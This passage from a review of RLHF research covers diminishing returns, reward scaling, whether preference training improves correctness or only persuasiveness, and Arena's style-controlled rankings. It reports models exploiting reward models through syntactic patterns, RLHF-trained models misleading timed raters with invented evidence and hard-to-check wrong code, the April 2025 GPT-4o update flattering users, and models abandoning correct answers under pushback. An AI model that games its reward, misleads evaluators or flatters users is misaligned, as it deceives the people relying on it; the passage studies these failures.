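The 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate still rose and then fell when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. The penalised model did better once they adjusted for length, but at low KL divergence it did worse than the unpenalised one. Tone or layout could still play a larger role.

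Some evidence suggests that style changes early in optimization. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicted how much more likely DPO had made it. Length predicted this best in weaker models and in models that a strong KL penalty had kept close to the reference. In *AlpacaFarm*, best-of-16 sampling shifted the output distribution by at most 1.84 nats of KL divergence but raised the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters.

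Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which answers from DPO models kept getting longer throughout training, but after a certain point the extra length no longer won more comparisons. This suggests that something other than models running out of style to add makes returns shrink, because in that case length should stop growing at about the time that gains stop.

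## What more data, compute and larger models add

A developer whose RLHF gains are shrinking can try adding prompts, sampling more answers, or using larger reward models and policies. Extra data and parameters bring predictable improvements in pretraining, but the gains from scaling RLHF are much less reliable and depend on the kind of judgement the reward is based on.

### Spending more on the same pipeline

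Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models from the GLM family, with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Their data were roughly 40% general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code.

Adding prompts did little to raise benchmark scores, which flattened early even with more than 200,000 prompts, while the reward kept rising. Larger reward models and more answers per prompt helped somewhat. The table shows average scores over five benchmarks after PPO; the average after SFT was 50.7.

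| | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 answers per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 answers per prompt | 53.0 | 53.6 |

With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 points. Generating 16 answers per prompt instead of four then added only 0.1. GRPO's averages were within about 0.3 points of PPO's, so changing the algorithm made little difference.

The averages combine gains on some tests with losses on others. In the run with the larger reward model and 16 answers, scores rose from 48.2 to 53.3 on competition mathematics and from 27.8 to 33.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 71.4 to 69.4.

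Scores on four reasoning tests rose much more when a reward model picked the best of several answers than when PPO trained on the same number of answers per prompt. The reward models could therefore pick out better answers than the policy learned to write, so at least part of the plateau on those tests comes from how training uses the reward rather than from the reward itself.

In chat, however, policies trained with the smaller reward model did better on AlignBench's open-ended questions than those trained with the larger one, and scores dropped markedly at 16 answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues suggest that a larger reward model fits more of the noise in human preferences.

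Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, training raised the average score on three reasoning tests by 4.4 points for the smallest policy, which had 9 billion parameters, but by only 1.9 for the largest. Larger models have less room to improve, which may explain some of this. The smallest policy averaged 32% before training, so its gain removed about 6.5% of its errors. A gain of 1.9 points would remove the same share of errors from a model that started at about 71%. The largest policy probably started well below that, given how hard these tests were in 2024, so having less room to improve is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gains also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the cause wasn't just a reward model too small for the policy.

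The researchers noted that answers grew longer, especially under GRPO, but they didn't measure how much of any gain came from style. The reward also mixed preferences with correctness labels, so the plateau in mathematics and code doesn't isolate the effect of training on human preference.

### Five million more prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tried a much larger increase in data, adding five million new prompts to an original one million. Their model of about 25 billion parameters had the same overall test score, 37.7, with the original prompts and with all six million. Performance in the larger run peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined, so training for longer wouldn't have helped.

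The reward in these runs came mostly from a model that compared each answer with a reference. The reference was a correct solution for reasoning tasks and, for other tasks, the answer that a Bradley-Terry reward model picked as the best of several SFT answers. A score of 0.5 meant the new answer was as good as the reference, and about 90% of the new prompts scored above this.

When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references. They also found that the policy had learned syntactic patterns that raised the reward without improving the answers, across mathematics, creative writing and instruction-following. Syntax is largely a matter of style, so this is fairly direct evidence that optimisation can go into style instead of quality. But the evidence comes from reading answers by hand, and the researchers didn't estimate how much of the stalled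 progress was due to these patterns.

They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards, adjusted for differences between subjects, because a low reward suggested that the policy hadn't yet found a way to exploit the reward. They also started training with code, then added mathematics, and only later everything else, because unit tests and known solutions are harder to exploit.

Together the changes raised the overall score from 37.7 to 38.8, and from 49.7 to 50.8 on a model of about 150 billion parameters. Human evaluators scored the larger model's answers higher than the baseline's (67.6 against 64.4). The improvement was clearest in science and mathematics. The 2.5-point gain in creative writing could have been due to chance.

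Scores fell when Shen and colleagues raised the share of new prompts they kept from 10% to 20% and 50%. They picked the lowest-scoring prompts first, so keeping more also brought in prompts whose rewards were easier to exploit. The result therefore shows that poor prompts can do harm, but not that adding more good ones would.

In these experiments, RLHF achieved surprisingly little for the resources it used. The trained policy was only about as good as sampling five answers from the SFT model and having a reward model pick the best. If rewards were normally distributed, the best of five would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is early on the curve of diminishing returns.

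### Which judgements improve with scale

More data improves reward models on some kinds of judgement. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to as many as 11,000 mathematics questions, and the models got better at picking correct solutions as the number of questions grew. For the same amount of data, adding new questions helped more than adding more solutions to the same questions.

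In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of judgements. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, counting the answer with more net votes as the preferred one.

With more training data, all three models got steadily better at rejecting answers with deliberate flaws, such as planted factual errors or replies to a different question. On six tests with known solutions, the largest model improved throughout, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none. No model got better at predicting subjective choices, whether made by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4, and the 72-billion-parameter model predicted these no better than the 7-billion one.

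Reward models without the Stack Exchange training show a similar split. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which they chose the preferred or correct answer, after a statistical correction for length and formatting.

| Test | 7B model, 7,000 training pairs | 7B model, 800,000 pairs | 72B model, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.3 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
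| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2 | 75.1 | 82.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

Training on about a hundred times as many pairs, with ten times as many parameters, added 4.8 points on Arena votes and 15.5 on knowledge questions. The two training sets differ in content as well as size, so not all of this is due to scale. Arena voters also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model could predict their votes, while knowledge questions have no such limit.

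Wang and colleagues looked at how the Stack Exchange models used style as they learned. Very early in training, a model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy then stayed about the same where voters had preferred the longer answer, and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data where they had preferred the shorter one. The models' choices followed length more closely than the voters' did, but this difference shrank with more data and larger models.

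The reward models thus learned the easy preference for length almost at once and spent most of their training on the exceptions to it. We would expect this order if style explains diminishing returns. But these models were learning to judge answers, and a policy learning to write them may not follow the same order.

Style also explains part of the flat results on subjective choices. As the reward models became more neutral about style, they matched Arena voters and GPT-4 less well, because both still favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. After the correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did match Arena votes better than the 7-billion one.

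Even with the correction, more training data brought no improvement. On the trained annotators' choices, the correction hardly changed the results, and more data didn't improve them either. Length and formatting therefore can't fully explain the lack of improvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that Stack Exchange votes and the test judgements conflict in other ways. Noise in the test labels could also flatten the curves.

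### When a program checks the answers

Training on verifiable rewards removes human taste from the reward. If human preference caused the plateau, these runs should keep improving.

They flatten too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how. In their longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model practised on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, and they tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. Its scores followed an S-shaped curve:

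score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, M is the amount needed to reach half of the eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run, with a ceiling of 64.5% and B = 1.7. With that value of B, the formula gives:

| Compute, as a multiple of M | Share of the eventual gain |
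|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 8 | 97% |

The first doubling after the halfway point adds 26% of the eventual gain, and the third adds 6%. The model still got about 35% of its attempts wrong at the ceiling, so it had not run out of problems to learn from.

Changes to the training recipe or the model can raise the ceiling. For one recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Better loss functions, larger batches and room for longer answers also raised it. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the training compute. A plateau can therefore come from rounding errors, which supports Hou and colleagues' suspicion that their algorithm, as well as their reward model, held back their results.

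In small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues, scores on held-out problems from the training collection kept improving, while scores on other benchmarks stalled early. Their reward contained no human preferences, but the pattern was similar to that in the GLM experiments, where the reward rose while benchmark scores flattened.

Later studies disagree about how soon the curve bends. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with verifiable rewards. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps, the S-shaped one and a "log-linear" one in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The two curves were often almost identical over that range. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while a run on mathematics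 and code bent toward a ceiling.

Meta has also reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model, according to Cheng and colleagues. But log-linear growth is a form of diminishing returns. If the first doubling of compute adds two points, the tenth also adds two points but needs 512 times as much additional compute.

A short training run can lead a developer to underestimate or overestimate the gains still to come. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that an S-shaped curve rises slowly near its start and its ceiling, and fastest in between. If g is the share of the eventual gain reached so far, the rate of improvement is proportional to g × (1 − g), the same expression that describes the compression of win rates. A run at 10% or 90% of its eventual gain therefore improves at about a third of the top rate. A developer who sees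 only a short, nearly flat stretch can't tell whether the gains are ending or just beginning.

Larger models may make better use of verifiable rewards. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that among Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones learned more from each sample, and that reusing training data up to 25 times worked nearly as well as collecting new data. The larger models' faster learning can be consistent with the shrinking gains of the larger GLM policies, because larger models usually start with higher scores and can therefore finish higher while gaining fewer points.

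### How much to blame on human preference

Training curves flatten even when the reward is for correct answers instead of human preference. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives this plateau from the dynamics of the algorithm, as the point where training settles.

Both kinds of training also narrow what a model writes, which leaves fewer differences between answers for further training to reward. Shen and colleagues saw the diversity of answers fall throughout RLHF and consider this a major limit on further gains. Cheng and colleagues found a similar narrowing with verifiable rewards. When they sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, the average number of distinct solution strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Still, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared among its earlier answers to the same question.

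Preference-based rewards seem to stop producing gains sooner. In the ByteDance experiments, scores on tasks checked by a program improved throughout training. Where a reward model could compare answers with a correct solution, scores improved until about step 2,800. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, or with SFT answers as references, scores peaked at about step 2,100 and then fell.

This is the closest comparison available here because all three results come from the same project, but the tasks differed as well as the rewards. A program can test code but not a short story, and writing scores might have levelled off early under any reward. The comparison also doesn't show how much longer the gains from verifiable rewards last, because those scores were still rising when training ended.

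In other studies, how long gains continue depends heavily on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, while their final one was still following its predicted curve at 100,000. Because both used the same kind of reward, we can't safely attribute a later plateau in one study than in another to the reward.

A result from Shen and colleagues suggests why preference-based rewards stop producing gains. They used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, to measure how much answers to the same prompt differed. When answers differed only slightly, the reward model without correct solutions gave them nearly the same score. Program checks distinguished such answers clearly, and the reward model with correct solutions distinguished them less clearly.

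A wrong digit changes a single character, while turning a paragraph into a list changes much of the text. A reward that responds only to large differences could therefore keep changing a model's layout after it has stopped improving its accuracy. The researchers suspect that learning such coarse differences too early, from tasks like creative writing and role-play, makes it harder for the model to learn fine ones later. But edit distance doesn't separate style from substance. Two essays with opposite arguments also differ in most of their words, and a difference in their reward scores may be justified.

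## Whether answers become more correct or only more convincing

Preference training can make people approve of a model's answers more often, either by improving the answers or by making their mistakes harder to spot. To tell which, researchers have to measure both approval and correctness before and after training.

### Timed raters and wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to solve an algorithmic problem in Python. A program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

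The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on example answers and then trained them with PPO, using three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and the arguments for them.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.
- For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, raters had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

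Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had written an answer.

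Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it did change the raters' verdicts:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

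The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The first two rows are enough to calculate how much of the added approval went to wrong answers. A rater makes an error by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. So if correctness stays the same, approvals of wrong answers rise by half the sum of the changes in approval and in error rate. For programming that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so nearly all the added approval went to wrong programs. With the general reading reward, wrong answers accounted for 8.4 of the 9.4 points of added approval. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while approvals of correct ones fell by 4.8.

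The raters were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, quoted the passage selectively and contradicted itself less. The model's programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and the wrong ones often passed every test the raters wrote. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it usually failed a rater's first test, and its clear structure made the error easy to find. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the rater tried.

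Little of this is style in the usual sense. An invented quotation is a false claim, so it makes the substance of an answer worse. The programs also became harder to read, so training for approval can hide errors without making answers tidier.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. The answers became more correct and misled raters much less often, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. PPO alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which probably comes from the flawed rewards.

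### Flaws in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reading models had little chance of learning to be correct. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

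If a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, the policy can still raise its reward by sounding right. Even before PPO, the published model chose option B 88.5% of the time. After PPO, the critics' copies of the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, but replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had it reason step by step, and stopped cutting the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near 50%, so the missing text explains most of the difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with the cuts, so part of the original result depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

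Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that RLHF software often shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out the set-up from the table.

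The critique greatly weakens the reading result as evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a competent developer would try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. But it includes no objection to the human measurements, and raters did approve more wrong answers after training.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. The critics would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human ratings.

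Chandna and colleagues' repeat of the reading experiment also provides evidence that answers become more correct, because a reward model trained on human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points once the story was available. But Llama 3.1 started at the level of guessing, which they mostly attribute to limited fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from reading ability the model already had.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

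Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval has misled people in practice, but they distinguish feedback from a product's users from the judgements of hired annotators. The best-known case involving user feedback is an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI finished releasing it in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied that this was incredibly powerful.

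The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made sycophancy worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users liked it.

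By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

The episode shows that users can prefer a model whose advice has become worse. The A/B tests couldn't reveal this because they measured the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI gives no figures, and because it made several changes at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up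 reward. It also doesn't report that the model got worse at mathematics or coding.

### Scores before and after the preference stage

The best evidence that preference training can make answers more correct comes from open models whose developers publish scores for each stage of training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, first with SFT, then with DPO and finally with verifiable rewards. The table gives scores before and after the DPO stage.

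| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
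| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 → 56.1 | 55.7 → 67.9 | – |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |

The gains in mathematics at 8 and 70 billion parameters are hard to attribute to style, because the final answer has to match a known solution. The models also became better at avoiding common misconceptions, but no better at recalling facts. Lambert's claim that the DPO stage also improved coding fits the results for the largest model, but the smallest one got worse on HumanEval.

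Scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares chat answers, rose far more than scores on any other test. DPO raised the average over the nine other tests reported for all three model sizes by 2.0 points for the smallest model, 1.2 for the middle one and 0.3 for the largest, while the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by about 20 points at every size. Chat therefore made up a larger share of the measured gain in larger models. A better chat score can reflect substance as well as style, but the other tests show little gain in substance for the largest model.

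The largest model's score in competition mathematics fell from 63.4, so having less room to improve can't explain the drop. The final training stage, which used verifiable rewards, raised the score to 67.3.

The table probably shows DPO at its best, because Lambert and colleagues chose the preference data for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models partly by their average score on these same tests. In earlier trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, most forms of preference training made the average worse:

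| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 55.2 |
| PPO | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| SimPO (a variant of DPO) | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which reduces the bias toward long answers. It was the only method that beat the SFT model, and it did so only with some settings.

According to Lambert's lecture, preference training also improved a broad range of scores for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. But Lambert adds that the Olmo 3 team had to choose between checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. Some scored highest with AI judges of chat, but the team released one that did better in mathematics, code and reasoning. The team would not have had to choose if approval and correctness had kept rising together.

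### Where the preference labels came from

The labels behind the gains in Tülu 3 came from GPT-4o rather than human raters. For each prompt, several models wrote four answers in total, and GPT-4o rated each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and one of the lower-rated answers became the rejected one. The choice of AI judge mattered little. When Lambert and colleagues compared five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, the trained models' average scores were all between 56.6 and 57.3.

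About 20,000 pairs for the smallest model depended even less on taste. GPT-4o rewrote prompts to relax one of their requirements. An answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected answer to the original, because it broke a requirement that the chosen answer met.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody judged the answers in about half of Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs. In those pairs, the chosen answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers. GPT-4.1 helped to select most of the remaining pairs.

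These results show that preference training can improve correctness, but not that training on human preferences can. The evidence from human labels is more limited. InstructGPT made up information less often but did worse on several benchmarks, and the repeat of the reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues covered only one task.

Replacing human raters doesn't prevent sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with 11 different messages, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The final training stage, which used verifiable rewards, didn't undo the change. Ordinary benchmarks miss this kind of error because the model answers each question once and is never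 challenged.

The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. When only one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. But among the models that wrote the answers, Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on only these two models' answers, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

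They repeated this with 15 pairs of models, and the trained model gave in more often when the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in was higher. DPO apparently picked up a difference between the two models that wasn't visible in any single pair of answers.

The same thing can happen with other models, but it doesn't have to. The official 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model gave in slightly less often after DPO than before. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in its preference data with answers from the two Qwen3 models, DPO made it give in more than twice as often as after SFT. They suggest drawing the answers from many models, as Tülu 3 did, so that chosen and rejected answers come from models with similar levels of sycophancy. They tested only small models on short factual answers, so larger models might respond differently.

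### When better style is a real improvement

In Interconnects, Lambert argues that the phrase "just style" undervalues what preference training does. He calls style a never-ending source of human value and notes that a book retelling familiar material, such as *Sapiens*, can become a bestseller. Many people attribute Llama 3's popularity with Chatbot Arena voters to its livelier personality. If training makes a model more fun to use, he says, it has added value, regardless of the model's benchmark scores.

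That argument is strongest when the user wants enjoyment or clarity. Tone and rhythm matter a lot in a bedtime story, as does a clear layout in repair instructions. Lambert also cites Starling Beta, a chat model whose answers became longer in a way he thinks helped readers.

It is weaker where people act on an answer that may be wrong, because the same polish can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Suppose that an answer is correct with probability q. Better presentation raises the chance that readers accept it by a if it is correct and by b if it is wrong. Accepting a correct answer is worth 1, and accepting a wrong one costs L:

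value of the better presentation = q × a − (1 − q) × L × b

In a made-up case, polish makes readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong:

| Chance that the answer is correct | Cost of accepting a wrong answer | Value of the polish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | +0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | −0.11 |

The same polish helps when a reliable model recommends a film but does harm when the advice concerns a drug dose, because approving a wrong answer there is more dangerous. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs, so the change had almost no benefit to offset even a small harm from approving them.

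Some features of style help readers notice errors, which makes b negative. For example, the clear structure of the program from before training let a rater find the bug. This kind of clarity is valuable even when a model is often wrong, but training for approval can remove it if raters reward answers in which they find nothing wrong.

The formula leaves out enjoyment, which is central to Lambert's argument. But people who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it too. OpenAI said afterwards that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where a pleasant answer can be a bad one.

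Lambert accepts that the argument has limits. He describes models that preference training made chattier but worse at mathematics and coding, and he criticises the version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for Chatbot Arena voters. He also doubts gains that appear only in AI judges' scores, because those scores don't show that anyone found the answers clearer or more enjoyable.

Researchers could test whether better style helps by giving people the same correct and incorrect claims in different styles and measuring how well they act on them. Neither approval rates nor benchmarks that check only the final answer can show this.

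## What leaderboards built on human votes measure

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people ask two unnamed AI models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer. It has collected more than 82 million votes, according to Arena. Developers advertise their models' places on its leaderboard, and Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by its scores.

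Arena's votes measure approval. Voters can miss errors just as hired raters do, and nobody pays them to check an answer. But they know what they wanted, because they are judging replies to their own questions.

### From votes to scores

A voter can pick one of the two answers, call a tie or mark both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. If the voter continues the conversation, the winning answer stays in it and two newly drawn models reply to the next message. When LMArena (2025), as the site's operator was then called, released 140,000 conversations, it found that about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation.

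Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with one strength for each model. It then multiplies the strengths by about 174, which puts them on the Elo scale:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A 200-point lead, for example, means a 76% chance of winning. The operators fix one model's score and measure the rest against it.

The average score of the five leading text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 by April 2026, according to Arena. A 500-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 95%. Win rates flatten as they approach 100% but scores don't, so scores are better for detecting a real plateau in approval. But the leading models also changed in size, pretraining and reasoning ability over those three years, so we can't tell from the rise how much preference training contributed.

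### Adding style to the formula

In August 2024 the site's operators, then a research group called LMSYS, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Their answer, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, was to add differences in length and Markdown formatting to the regression:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

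Each style feature starts as a relative difference:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Twenty extra tokens therefore matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The relative difference is 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then normalised the features to make their coefficients comparable.

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. A model's adjusted strength estimates how well it would do if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting.

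Suppose models A and B are equally strong and format their answers alike, but A's answer is one normalised unit longer. A's log-odds of winning are then 0.249, which gives it a 56% chance, the same as a 43-point rating lead would. A one-unit advantage in each of lists, headers and bold text adds only another 13 points in total.

The formatting coefficients are small partly because the regression also includes length. Without length, they were 0.111 for lists, 0.044 for headers and 0.056 for bold text, almost three times their total with length included. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so a regression that leaves out length attributes some of the effect of length to formatting.

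Style control changed the overall rankings considerably. Tied models share a rank in this table.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

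Grok-2-mini fell twelve places, while the top model kept its position under every version of the control. LMSYS also wrote in its summary that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls applied it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

### Why the correction can err in both directions

The regression gives each model a strength score that captures its general quality, so the length coefficient depends largely on how results vary between the same two models. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

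But a longer answer may also be more thorough. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of the reasoning's value to length, and style control would then remove that value from the scores of models that usually write long answers.

The correction also covers only the kinds of style it measures, such as headings. A friendly opening or a confident tone can win votes too, and those votes still raise the model's adjusted strength.

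In a made-up case, model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are on average one unit longer. Style control subtracts 43 points for the extra length, which leaves A 27 ahead. If half of the length effect came from useful content, the fair lead would be 49 points. If the extra length added nothing useful and A's warm tone accounted for another 20 points, the fair lead would be 7.

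Randomised trials could separate these cases by showing voters the same answer in different lengths or layouts. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials. The experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* came close to this. Its crowd workers usually rejected longer versions of an answer but chose more structured ones.

Arena's coefficients suggest nearly the opposite, with a large effect for length and small ones for formatting. The length coefficient may therefore reflect a good deal of useful content, and the formatting coefficients may understate how much people like structure. But the two groups of raters differed, and the longer rewrites were probably padded.

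### Emojis and tone

By 2025 many models had become noticeably more cheerful. LMArena's follow-up post that April, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, describes an extended correction that also accounts for the number of emojis and the tone of each model's replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated this tone from very negative to very positive, and was instructed to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation.

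Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena thinks reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for harshness.

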